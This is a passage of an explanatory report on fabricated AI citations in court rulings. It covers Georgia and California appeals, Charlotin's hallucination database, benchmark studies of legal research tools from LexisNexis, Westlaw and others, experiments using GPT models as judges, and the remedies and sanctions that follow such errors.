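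This reading weakens the argument that the law is hopelessly vague, but the Fifth Circuit left the new judge to decide whether the law is constitutional. It gave that judge ten pages of instructions on how to read the law and which precedents to apply. Haynes did not join the instructions, but they carry the court's authority because the other two judges on the three-judge panel form a majority.

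### The law after the ruling

The state could not yet enforce the blocked parts of the law when Arrington wrote, the day after the decision, that it could enforce the law again. McKenna Raney, a lawyer for the plaintiffs at the American Civil Liberties Union of Mississippi, told the Associated Press that those parts would take effect seven days after the deadline for requesting a rehearing, or seven days after the court denied a request. The deadline is usually 14 days in a case that doesn't involve the federal government, so without an extension or a request, the state could have enforced the whole law from about 12 November.

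As of early December, there appeared to be no reports of a rehearing request, the new judge's name or any further ruling. The plaintiffs can still ask the new judge for another injunction, but they would have to justify it under the Fifth Circuit's narrower reading of the law.

Raney called it "heartening" that the specific lessons the court mentioned could continue, but said it was still "murky" what else teachers could discuss. The attorney general's office and Wingate's chambers did not immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment. The legal commentator Lat (2026), in *Judicial Notice (10.25.26)*, called the opinion "a benchslap for the ages" ("benchslap" is slang for a judge's public rebuke).

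## How many other rulings have contained AI errors?

Besides the rulings withdrawn in New Jersey and Mississippi, at least four orders by state trial judges in Georgia and California relied on cases that do not exist. Appeals courts dealt with all four between June 2025 and May 2026. A lawyer supplied the false citations each time, and nothing in the appeals courts' accounts suggests that the judge or the judge's staff had used AI. Only one of the lawyers is known to have admitted using AI.

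| Case and date of appeal ruling | Error in the trial court's order | How it got there | AI use | Who raised it | Result on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shahid v. Esaam, Georgia, 30 June 2025 | Two nonexistent cases | The winning side's lawyer apparently drafted the order | Suspected | The losing side, on appeal | Order vacated, new hearing |
| Campos and Munoz, California, 5 March 2026 | Nonexistent cases | The losing side's lawyer drafted the order | Suspected | The losing side, late in the appeal | Order upheld |
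| Payne v. State, Georgia, 5 May 2026 | At least 11 false or misused citations | A prosecutor drafted most of the order | Admitted | The Georgia Supreme Court | Order vacated, new order required |
| H. C. v. Contreras, California, 28 May 2026 | One nonexistent case and a misread statute | The judge copied a brief | Suspected | The losing side, before the ruling | Order reversed, new judge |

### A divorce order in Georgia

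*Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), a Georgia Court of Appeals decision, concerned a divorce that Sufyan Esaam filed for in April 2022. He served his wife, Nimat Shahid, by publication, which means giving public notice to someone the filer says he cannot find. A trial court granted the divorce that July. In October 2023, Shahid asked the court to reopen the case, saying that she had moved to Texas after they separated and that Esaam had not made a reasonable effort to locate her.

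The trial court held a hearing and denied Shahid's petition. Its order relied on two cases that don't exist, Epps and Hodge. According to the order, Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, had prepared it. She had already cited both cases in her response to the petition, along with five others that also appear to be fictitious.

Shahid pointed out the two fictitious cases when she appealed. Lynch did not respond to that argument, and her brief cited 15 cases, of which seven were fictitious and four were real but irrelevant. She used one of the fictitious cases, Johnson v. Johnson, to ask for attorney's fees. The appeals court fined Lynch $2,500, the most its rules allow, payable to Shahid.

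The court also vacated the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the first hearing, and without one, Georgia's appeals courts presume that the trial court followed the law. The panel held that the two nonexistent cases were enough to rebut that presumption.

The judges suspected AI but said they could "only speculate", and made no finding about who or what had put the cases in the order. They noted that 73% of the citations in Lynch's brief were bogus and called this consistent with a general-purpose language model. They cited research in which such models hallucinated at least 75% of the time when asked about a court's core ruling. The comparison is weak because the research measured wrong answers to questions, not the share of bad citations in a brief. The invented volume and page numbers are better evidence of AI use.

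### A murder case in Georgia

Hannah Payne is serving life in prison plus 13 years for murdering Kenneth Herring, falsely imprisoning him and possessing a firearm during the crime. In September 2025, the trial court denied her motion for a new trial in an order that a prosecutor had drafted with AI.

The errors came up on 18 March 2026, during oral argument in Payne's appeal to the Georgia Supreme Court. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that Chief Justice Nels Peterson asked the prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, why she had filed a proposed order full of false case law. She replied that she did not believe the citations had been in her version, which had since been revised.

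Nine days later, Leslie acknowledged in an affidavit that she had used AI for the proposed order and the briefs opposing a new trial. According to *Payne v. State* (Land, 2026), the justices had listed nine citations in the order that were either to nonexistent cases or to cases that did not support the point. Leslie identified 12 more bad citations in her trial court briefs, and the justices found at least one that she had missed. Two of these additional citations were also in the order, so it contained at least 11 bad citations in total.

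Leslie said the errors were unintentional and did not affect "the correctness of the trial court's ruling", according to Law360's *Ga. Prosecutor Suspended Over AI Errors In Murder Case*. The Supreme Court vacated the order without deciding whether she was right, and told the trial court to issue a new one that neither side's lawyers had written. Payne's motion for a new trial went back to the judge who had signed the flawed order.

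The court suspended Leslie from practicing before it for six months and required 12 extra hours of legal training. It also admonished the district attorney's office. Two justices dissented from the admonishment because the district attorney had apologized, disciplined Leslie and promised a policy on AI. The court did not sanction the trial judge, but noted that its ruling would not affect any proceedings by the state commission that disciplines judges.

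### Two family cases in California

In the March 2026 case, a San Diego court had denied Joan Pablo Torres Campos shared custody and visitation of a dog he had owned with his former partner, Leslie Ann Munoz. According to ABA Journal's *Appeals court upholds trial order citing fake cases*, the appeals court agreed that the trial court had "erred by citing and relying in material part on fictional cases", but upheld the order because Torres's own lawyer had drafted it and Torres had objected much too late.

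According to the law firm AALRR, the delay arose because neither side nor the court checked the invented cases before the court entered the order. The appeals court dismissed Torres's appeal after his lawyer missed the deadline for the opening brief, and Torres first mentioned the invented cases in his second motion to revive it.

Munoz's lawyer defended the citations in a passage that The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reproduces. Torres had claimed that one case did not exist, and the lawyer blamed that claim on "inadequate database searches". The lawyer called the citation to the other case a typographical mistake and supplied a corrected one. The lawyer described the corrected case as being about spousal support and a husband's illness.

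Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026) reports that the court fined a lawyer $5,000 for repeatedly citing fabricated cases. The court also warned judges to verify authorities before signing orders. This appears to be the reprimand that a San Diego judge mentioned at Stanford in April. A copy of a later modification in State Bar of California's *Panel 2 Written Materials* shows that the court certified the opinion for publication, so other California courts can cite it as precedent.

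Another California appeals court did so twelve weeks later. In *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026), a mother in Fresno County had asked for a restraining order to protect her young son from his father. After four days of evidence, the father's lawyer filed a closing brief that cited "Enrique M. v. Angelina V. (2005) 15 Cal.App.5th 788". A real case has that name, but it dates from 2004, has a different citation and concerns custody. The 2005 date alone should have raised suspicion, because the cited series of reports did not begin until 2016.

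The mother's lawyer told the judge that the case did not exist and that the brief misstated the legal definition of abuse. The judge then copied both passages into the ruling almost word for word, changing the mother's first name to "Mother" but keeping a typo, a missing space after a section symbol.

The misstated definition may have done more harm than the invented case. The ruling defined abuse as requiring a reasonable fear of imminent serious injury, but that is only one of four alternatives in the statute. Another is intentionally or recklessly causing bodily injury. The mother had alleged that the father hit the boy, so she could have won without proving that fear. The appeals court reversed the ruling and sent the case to a new judge. It also faulted the original judge for ignoring a request to explain the decision.

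The opinion doesn't mention AI, but Charlotin lists it in his database of AI errors as a case in which AI use is "implied". An invented case with a real name and an impossible citation looks like a language model's work. However, the judge's own mistake was copying a brief after a warning, which doesn't require AI.

### A near miss and some rulings abroad

A federal court in California narrowly avoided a similar error. Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge whom the court had appointed as a special master to handle part of a case, believed the invented citations in a brief and "almost" put them into an order, according to Ars Technica's *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing* (2025). He discovered the problem when he could not verify some of the citations, and the law firms had to pay $31,100.

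The errors in the US state cases all began with lawyers, but in some foreign cases the person who decided the case is suspected of using AI. Charlotin lists an order from the Mumbai bench of India's company law tribunal that put the firm Essel Infraprojects into insolvency proceedings. A lawyer for the firm's suspended director said that all but two of the Supreme Court judgments the order cited could not be verified. In May 2026 India's Supreme Court treated the allegation, which was still unproven, as a question of integrity and asked for a sworn list of the disputed citations.

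Charlotin also attributes four fabricated cases to an Indian judge's use of an unidentified AI tool, in a matter that reached the Andhra Pradesh High Court in January 2026. In Canada, Québec's Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's decision in April 2026 because it relied on nonexistent authorities, though AI use is inferred in that case too.

### What the Charlotin database counts

Damien Charlotin began the database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem for courts. He had identified 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction.

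An entry is normally a decision in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, so most entries record a court catching someone else's error. Charlotin also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he calls a judgment call. Some cases ended in a fine or suspension, but many ended in only a warning.

He does not publish a separate total for errors in rulings. The closest substitute is a count of the US entries by Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data vendor that downloaded the database on 12 October.

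| Who used AI, as listed | US entries |
|---|---|
| People without a lawyer | 885 |
| Lawyers, including entries that also list someone else | 587 |
| Neither (judges, prosecutors, experts and others) | About 20 |
| All | 1,492 |

Judges make up only part of the last group, but some rulings are counted under lawyers because Charlotin lists both a lawyer and a judge for cases like Contreras. The database probably includes no more than a few dozen US rulings, or 2% to 3% of its US entries.

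Two versions of the database from May 2026 suggest the number is low. Of roughly 100 recent entries at the top of the two lists, three list a judge as a user of AI and one lists an arbitrator. Even this count overstates how often judges misuse AI, because one of the three is Payne, where the database lists both the judge and the prosecutor but the Georgia Supreme Court found only that the prosecutor had used AI.

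AI use is also unconfirmed in much of the database. By Vaquill AI's count, 321 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers list the AI tool only as "Implied". The total is therefore a reasonable measure of how often courts suspect hallucinations, but a less certain one of how often AI caused the errors.

### Why most errors in rulings would stay hidden

All four state orders became public examples because somebody appealed, which takes money and usually a lawyer. If a party settles, gives up or never looks up the citations, the error doesn't appear in any database.

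An appeal doesn't guarantee discovery either. Peter Henderson, who co-wrote the Princeton study of citation errors, said he expected that cases like the Georgia divorce were not happening every day yet. He thought a "few hallucinated citations go overlooked" because opposing parties usually flag them, according to Ars Technica's *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*. That safeguard failed in later cases. In the dog case, neither side noticed in time, and in Contreras, the mother's lawyer noticed at once but the judge ignored the warning.

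Charlotin's findings also depend on which courts' records are easy to search. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reported that the database had about 720 federal and 340 state cases in June. State courts handle the great majority of American lawsuits, so a search that covered both systems equally would almost certainly have found more state cases than federal ones. Federal filings are in one electronic system, whereas many state trial orders never appear in a public database.

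Legal databases' warnings may not help with errors by judges. UNC Law Library quotes a notice that Westlaw puts on decisions discussing hallucinated cases, stating that the citations "are not attributable to the Court". That is correct when a judge is criticizing a lawyer's brief, but it would be wrong for an order like the one in Shahid, where the court adopted the citations as its own.

No official body counts the federal rulings that contain AI errors. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts said in October 2025 that it did not systematically track such incidents, and it does not appear to have announced a count since. The known rulings are therefore a minimum, and the actual number is probably well above it.

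### Why there is no error rate

Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." His quarterly counts also fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By 23 November he had logged 117 for the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools.

The decline is probably real, but it looks larger than it is in the latest figures because Charlotin keeps finding older cases. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and the publication of Robert's article, but Charlotin had logged only 117 cases for the whole quarter. If both figures come from the same list, at least 33 of the new entries were for decisions made before October. Courts can also take months to rule on a bad filing, and longer to review a bad order. The order in Contreras was based on a tentative ruling from December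 2024, and the reversal came 17 months later.

Measuring how risky it is for judges to use AI would require knowing how many rulings they had produced with its help, as well as how many of those were bad. The Northwestern survey covered how often judges used AI tools and for which tasks, but not how many rulings resulted. If federal judges had issued 500 AI-assisted rulings by July 2025, the two known failures that month would be 0.4% of them. If they had issued 50,000, the share would be 0.004%. Nothing published rules out either number, and neither percentage includes errors that nobody has found.

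The Georgia and California orders would not belong in that calculation, because the lawyers supplied the errors. To measure the separate risk of adopting a party's text, researchers would need to know how many orders contain text from briefs or proposed orders, which courts don't routinely record either.

A more practical approach would be to draw a random sample of rulings and check every citation, quotation and statement about the record. This would catch errors that no party had noticed and would not depend on judges admitting they use AI. It would not show who or what caused each error, but checking a matching sample from before ChatGPT came out in late 2022 would at least show how many such mistakes judges and clerks made without it.

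## How often do the AI tools that judges use get the law wrong?

In his April 2026 report on judges' use of AI, Wu cited a 2024 Stanford study in which research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters made mistakes on 17% to 33% of questions. Both companies told him their tools had improved significantly since then. That is probably true, because the underlying models are much better, but it is hard to say by how much because later tests have used different questions and mostly different products.

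### The Stanford study

For *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 legal questions to three legal AI tools in the spring of 2024. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research search cases and statutes, while Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI searches only the company's own guides for lawyers. The researchers also put the questions to OpenAI's GPT-4, without letting it search. They registered the questions publicly before the test, so they could not choose ones they knew the tools would get wrong.

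Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam courses. Another 70 depended on the court or the date, such as questions about overturned cases. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise that a good answer would correct.

The researchers graded every answer by hand. They called an answer hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim it was cited for. They called it incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave correct information without a source. A separate grader, who had only the written criteria, regraded 48 of the answers and agreed with the first grade on 85% of them.

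| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the legal research tools. Ask Practical Law AI looks better in the last column than it should because many of its answers were incomplete. Excluding incomplete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers contained hallucinations, compared with about 45% for each of the Thomson Reuters tools. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words, while Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. One false statement was enough to fail an answer, so longer answers had more chances to fail.

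Many of the errors involved real sources. One Westlaw answer included the false claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. Another included the claim that a court had recognized players' property rights in the online game Second Life, but the opinion only described an announcement by the company being sued. Lexis+ AI presented a California rule on vehicle searches as good law and cited the case that had overturned it. Westlaw's tool also invented a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules, an error that would matter to bankruptcy judges, the most regular AI users in the Northwestern survey.

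The vendors used a narrower definition of hallucination. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues thought this could be true only if it meant that the links led to real documents. After the test, LexisNexis released a new version of its tool and said it was not promising perfection, only that the linked citations would be free of hallucinations. Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access to AI-Assisted Research three times, so the first version of the study did not include it. The company granted access after the researchers published that version.

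The researchers deliberately included questions on difficult points, so the 17% and 33% are not the chance that a typical question from a judge's chambers would have gotten a bad answer in 2024. They are not current error rates either. Westlaw's tool apparently ran on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Thomson Reuters now offers a feature called Deep Research that plans a search strategy, runs the searches, and evaluates each source's authority and jurisdiction. A tool that did all of this well would not have made the Nebraska mistake. The company also advertises its CoCounsel Legal product as "Fiduciary-Grade AI", a term that does not correspond to any particular error rate.

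### Newer tests of research tools

*VLAIR* (2025), a report by Vals AI, a US company that evaluates AI systems, compared four AI products with a group of lawyers on the same 200 legal research questions. The products were ChatGPT and three tools made for legal work (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). Large law firms supplied the questions and reference answers. The lawyers had two weeks and could use any research tool without generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

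Accuracy made up half of each score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity 10%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT and the legal-specific tools both averaged 80%, compared with 71% for the lawyers, according to Alexi. The legal-specific tools scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT on sources.

Answers could earn partial credit for accuracy, so a score of 80% does not mean that a fifth of them were wrong. An answer with a small mistake could earn two of the three points, and a tool that failed to respond got none. The lawyers also lost points because their short answers sometimes left out parts of the model answer. But they scored 100% on a question about California's remedies for people who buy through an unlicensed broker, which they understood to be about securities. Some of the AI products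 took it to be about real estate, and their scores ranged from 3% to 80%.

Vals AI disclosed that at least one of the companies it tested was also its customer. It let vendors withdraw before publication. At least one major vendor took part but kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that all the market leaders were missing. The published scores therefore come only from companies willing to publish them, and probably make legal AI tools in general look somewhat better than they were.

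An earlier Vals report, from February 2025, covered document work that some judges use AI for, such as summaries, transcripts and chronologies. It included four products, one of them Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). LexisNexis withdrew, saying that a major upgrade to its product had made the results out of date, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025).

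Stanford researchers tested Westlaw and LexisNexis products again, but on a specialized task. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a given state's unemployment insurance law contains a given provision. They took the correct answers from a compilation by lawyers at the US Department of Labor. Westlaw's tool for comparing state laws was right 58% of the time, and Lexis+ AI was right 64% of the time. Always answering yes would have scored 50%.

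Westlaw's tool found 91% of the provisions in the compilation, but half of the provisions it reported were not in it. Lexis+ AI reported far fewer false provisions but missed 71% of the real ones, and a judge would find omissions harder to catch than false provisions.

The researchers' own tool, STARA, scored 83%. When they checked its apparent mistakes, they found that many were omissions by the government's lawyers, which raised its score to 92%. They did not do the same check for the commercial tools, which may also be more accurate than reported. Westlaw's tool was also at a disadvantage because it accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut most of the background. Few federal judges need to compare the laws of 50 states, so these results give little indication of how the tools would perform on an ordinary research question.

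### Invented citations and misstated holdings

In the Princeton study, Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight ChatGPT models from late 2023 to late 2025 and checked the more than 8,000 resulting citations. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if the name and page number belonged to different cases. About 25% of the citations from GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024 but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1, the newest model tested.

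Those rates are per citation, and the models produced about 11 citations per document on average. If each citation independently had a 6.57% chance of being false, about half of documents with 11 citations would contain at least one false citation. At 1.23%, about one in eight would. The real shares are probably lower, because false citations tend to occur together.

There are no comparable figures over time for misstated holdings, but a test from October 2026 shows that they are still a problem. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) used 5,314 passages from court opinions that each cite a case and briefly describe its holding. With the description removed, a model had to pick the correct holding from five options. The best of six general-purpose models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, was right 88.2% of the time.

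In 1,670 of the passages, Demir then replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case and added the option "none". Gemini picked a wrong holding in 37.8% of those passages, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 in 81.1%, and GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, in 85.6%. The test resembles what happens when a research tool misses the controlling case and returns similar ones. The models were mostly cheaper versions, with little time to reason and no ability to search, so a good legal product should do better.

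A second model can catch some of these errors. Demir also tested "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. Accepting Gemini's answer only when a decision model agreed cut its wrong picks from 18.4% of passages to 9.4%. But it also created more unnecessary work for people, who would have had to review 12.7% of passages even though the correct holding was among the options, up from 3.0%.

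In tools that search a legal database, invented citations have probably declined faster than misstated holdings, because retrieval mainly prevents invented cases, but none of these studies tracked both errors over time. According to Demir, Charlotin's database had 2,203 entries on 19 October 2026, and 933 of them (42%) involved a real authority cited for something it does not support. That share shows the problem is common, but not whether it is growing.

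AI tools built for legal work can lead to such errors too. In Mercante v. Tarzia, also in October 2026, a federal court in New York reviewed filings whose author admitted taking statements of law from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

### Do the tests cover the versions judges use?

*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of research on legal AI, notes that the studies measure different tasks and that each covers particular tools at one point in time. There is a clear mismatch between those tests and the tools that judges named in the Northwestern survey.

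| Tool | Judges who had used it | Most relevant test | What the test covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw's AI research features | 38.4% | Magesh and colleagues, May 2024 | Legal research |
| ChatGPT | 28.6% | Vals AI, July 2025 | Legal research |
| CoCounsel | About 21% | Vals AI's earlier report, February 2025 | Document work |
| Gemini | About 15% | Demir, October 2026 | Picking a holding, without search |
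| LexisNexis's AI products | 8% | Afane and colleagues, published March 2026 | Comparing state laws |

None of these tests covers the current version of Westlaw's research assistant or CoCounsel on ordinary legal research, judges' most common use of AI. Westlaw, the most popular tool, has the oldest research test, a 2024 test of its AI-Assisted Research feature. The survey can't show how many judges still use that feature, because Jaitley and colleagues listed it and the newer Deep Research as a single option.

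Courts that buy these tools could test them, and vendors presumably have internal figures. Until someone publishes results for the current versions, a judge has no good basis for assuming that Westlaw's tool is wrong a third of the time or almost never.

### The memo with ten fake cases

The surveyed judge described an AI memo in which 10 of the 11 cases were fake, which suggests a far higher error rate than any of the recent tests found. The judge, who could not name the tool, wrote that "it clearly wasn't reliable".

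If each citation independently had a 6.57% chance of being false, as with GPT-5.1 in the Princeton study, a result that bad would occur about once or twice in 100 billion memos. Even at GPT-3.5's 25%, it would occur about eight times in a million. The tool may have been older or weaker than any of those models, or the question may have been so obscure that the model had almost no real cases to draw on. A model that lacks the right cases for one paragraph probably lacks them for the next, so errors cluster in the same document.

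The story can't be used to estimate how often AI tools fail, because it has no date and judges are more likely to remember and repeat a disaster than a memo with no mistakes. It does show that a clerk could easily get access to a tool that failed this badly. This clerk was unusually well placed to notice the failure because she had just researched the question herself, which a clerk who uses AI instead of doing the research would not have done.

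### Experiments with AI as the judge

Eric Posner, the law professor who warned in April that judges can't gamble on AI, has also run experiments in which AI performed fairly well. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide an appeal that the researchers Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The appeal was based on a real war crimes case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The question was whether a general who had supplied an army could be guilty of aiding its crimes without specifically directing his help toward them.

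Posner and Saran ran four versions of the experiment, 25 times each. The precedent supported either upholding the conviction or reversing it, and the defendant was either remorseful or openly contemptuous of the tribunal. His attitude should have had no bearing on the legal question.

The defendant's attitude significantly affected the judges' decisions but not GPT-4o's. When the precedent supported the conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while only about 40% of the judges did. The judges had only an hour, and three of the 31 gave reasons that supported the opposite result from the one they chose. None of GPT-4o's 100 decisions contained this contradiction.

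The model followed precedent less faithfully than this suggests. It upheld the conviction in 98% of runs when the precedent supported that result, but also in about 76% when the precedent supported reversal. Posner and Saran think it may be biased toward affirming. The precedent was persuasive but not binding, so ignoring it was not necessarily a legal error. In a later run, they told the model that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. The defendant's attitude still had no significant effect, and the precedent no longer had one either. The way a judge words a request could therefore change how much weight the model gives to the law.

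In a second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on a case about a car accident. They varied the legal rule, how sympathetic the parties were and where the accident happened. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time and the judges did not, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*. Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but acknowledge that a judge applying a flexible standard may be using legitimate discretion.

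People disagree about whether consistency makes a better judge. GPT-4o decided more like the law students in the same experiment than like the judges, and Posner and Saran took this as a sign that it was not ready to be a judge. Someone who thinks judges should stick to precedent could reasonably conclude the opposite.

More important for reliability in chambers, the model did not have to find any law, because the researchers gave it the statute, a real precedent, both sides' briefs and a statement of agreed facts. A clerk who uses AI for research is asking it to supply some of that material, and that is where the invented cases come from. A model that follows precedent will also follow a fake one if someone puts it in the file.

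The experiment also did not test the common risk that an AI summary will omit details that matter to the legal analysis. The trial judgment was too long for GPT-4o, so the model first summarized it and then decided the appeal from its own summary. Posner and Saran acknowledge this risk but did not report how many such details the summary omitted.

### How often people make the same mistakes

An AI tool that gets one answer in ten wrong might still be an improvement if clerks make mistakes more often. These studies don't allow that comparison, because none measured how often rulings written without AI contain false citations or misstate the record. Reversal rates are a poor substitute, because appeals courts often reverse over a disagreement about the law and may never notice a wrong quotation.

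The Labor Department's compilation of unemployment laws takes a team of federal attorneys more than six months, yet it still has omissions. When Afane and colleagues corrected for them, STARA's accuracy rose by nine percentage points, or about 150 of the 1,647 questions. They looked only where STARA and the compilation disagreed, so there could be more omissions. This shows that careful lawyers miss things in a huge search, but a judge's clerk normally looks for a few relevant authorities, not every provision in 50 states.

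There is less evidence on citations. Liu and colleagues came across more than ten typos that lawyers had made in federal appeals briefs filed before 2022, while using the briefs to test AI citation checkers. These don't provide an error rate, because they were lawyers' mistakes and the researchers had not set out to count them.

The comparison would also depend on the kind of error. Invented cases were rare before language models, so almost any rate of them is worse than what judges were used to. But lawyers and clerks have always misread some cases, and AI could plausibly do better or worse. The CorMedix opinion reported three investors' defeats as victories, and nobody has measured how often a clerk working without AI makes that mistake.

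## What does an AI error in a ruling do to the parties and to trust in courts?

A judge can reject a false citation in a brief, but once the citation is in a ruling, people have to obey that ruling. A court can hold someone in contempt for disobeying an injunction, even if a higher court later overturns it. Mississippi had to stop enforcing its DEI law in July 2025 because of an order that relied partly on four witnesses who may not exist.

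Judges and lawyers in other cases may also rely on the ruling. In *Judges Using AI Wrongly Is Not Just a Problem*, Schlegel argues that the damage from a lawyer's error usually ends with the case, while a judge's error can become precedent. This applies most to appeals courts like the one in Louisiana where he sits, but lawyers also cite district judges' opinions, as some did with the CorMedix opinion.

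A brief also has an opponent with a strong reason to check it, while no one has that job for a ruling. The losing side may look for errors, but the winner has good reason to leave the ruling alone, and appeals judges read it only if someone appeals. In Mississippi, the public first learned of the nonexistent case in the corrected order because reporters at Mississippi Today tried to look it up.

### What the losing side can do

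A party that finds an invented citation normally starts with the judge who signed the ruling.

| Remedy | What the party has to show | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Letter or motion to correct | The ruling contains errors | The party that found them |
| Motion for reconsideration | A clear mistake of law or fact, new evidence, or a change in the law | The party asking, and the other side if it has to respond |
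| Appeal | A mistake that affected the result | Both sides, over months or years |
| Reassignment | The judge may be unable to set the mistake aside, or a reasonable observer would doubt the judge's impartiality | Both sides, because a new judge has to learn the case |

A letter or motion to correct is cheap and fast. In both July 2025 cases, the court took the flawed ruling off the docket a day after the lawyers pointed out the errors. But the party has to pay its own lawyers to find the court's errors, and the judge decides how much to explain. Wingate, for example, refused to restore his original order because courts need not "preserve superseded orders containing clerical errors once corrected", according to a list of court decisions on AI compiled by the law firm Ropes & Gray.

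New Jersey's federal court normally allows 14 days to file a motion for reconsideration, which asks the judge to change the result. The CorMedix opinion had been public for 22 days when the company's lawyer wrote to Neals, so the company had probably missed the deadline. Neals reconsidered the ruling anyway, since judges can revise most rulings until the case ends.

An appeal is expensive and often has to wait for a final judgment. If CorMedix settles first, no appeals court will review the ruling. A party that wins an appeal may recover its "costs" from the side that won in the lower court, but these are mainly filing and copying fees, not lawyers' bills. In an unrelated case from Texas, the Fifth Circuit (2025) vacated an injunction and ordered the side that had obtained it to pay the other side's costs on appeal. A party that won before a judge who made an AI error could also have to pay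 such costs, even if it had no part in the error.

Reassignment is rare, but the Fifth Circuit took a case from Wingate in October 2026 and had done so before. In 2016, it removed him from a lawsuit against the utility Entergy for taking too long to rule on motions, according to Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use*.

### When an invented citation is harmless

Federal courts must disregard errors that do not affect a party's substantial rights, a rule known as harmless error. In a civil appeal, the party complaining about the error normally has to show that it was harmful. Under the leading Supreme Court case, Kotteakos v. United States (1946), the appeals court must consider whether the error itself substantially influenced the decision, even if the rest of the record supports the result.

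The harm from an AI error depends a good deal on the kind of ruling. Appeals judges decide afresh whether a complaint states a valid claim, because that is a question of law. They can uphold the ruling for reasons the trial judge never gave, so a false citation does little harm if real cases support the same rule. For example, one of the false quotations in the CorMedix opinion, "classic evidence of scienter", supported a sound legal point.

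Appeals courts give trial judges much more leeway on injunctions, child custody and findings of fact than on questions of law. They mostly ask whether the judge weighed the evidence reasonably, which they can't judge properly if some of the evidence is invented. Four invented witnesses are therefore much harder to excuse than one invented precedent. A misstated rule can also decide a case, as the wrong definition of abuse may have done in Fresno.

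Georgia's appeals courts vacated the orders in the murder and divorce cases without deciding whether the results were right. This takes more time for everyone, but it is probably better when false material is a large part of the reasoning. Otherwise the appeals judges would have to supply the missing reasons, and the losing party would never get a properly reasoned decision from the judge who heard the case.

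### How courts punish lawyers

Lawyers cannot defend a false citation by saying it did no harm. Legal Insurrection, a conservative legal blog, quotes a New York judge who found that some of a lawyer's fake quotations "happened to be arguably correct statements of law" but held that they were no less frivolous for it. Rule 11 of the federal civil rules makes lawyers responsible for the factual and legal basis of whatever they sign, and state courts have similar rules.

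In September 2026, the New Mexico Supreme Court punished a lawyer for an error much like Wingate's. Defense lawyer Stephen Aarons had used ChatGPT to summarize a murder trial, and his brief contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist. The court fined him $5,000, held him in contempt and said it would refer him to a disciplinary board, according to *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (Scarcella, 2026). Aarons called the error an honest mistake.

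A lawyer can also be disciplined more than once for the same AI error. Matthew Reeves admitted that ChatGPT had invented citations in two motions he filed in Alabama, according to the Oklahoma Supreme Court's *State of Oklahoma ex rel. OBA v. Reeves*. The motions contained five problematic citations. On 23 July 2025, the day the New Jersey and Mississippi rulings were removed from the docket, a federal judge reprimanded Reeves, removed him from the case and referred him to the bar. Oklahoma's reprimand in May 2026 was the fourth time he had been formally disciplined over the same incident, according to The Law Reporters' *Lawyer Faces Fresh Reprimand Over AI ‘Hallucination’ Filings as Fallout Widens* (2026).

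Clients can suffer too. In June 2026, a federal judge in Mississippi punished four lawyers and canceled a civil trial because both sides had cited fake cases, Axios reported.

The closest comparison with the two federal judges, Neals and Wingate, is the Eleventh Circuit's *Judicial Complaint No. 11-26-90094*. A lawyer had filed a brief citing nonexistent cases. She said she had uploaded the wrong version by accident, that she had not written it, and that her daughter might have used AI to prepare it. Neals and Wingate also blamed an early draft and someone else's use of AI. The lawyer's corrected brief still cited at least one case that did not support her point, and Wingate's corrected order still cited a nonexistent case.

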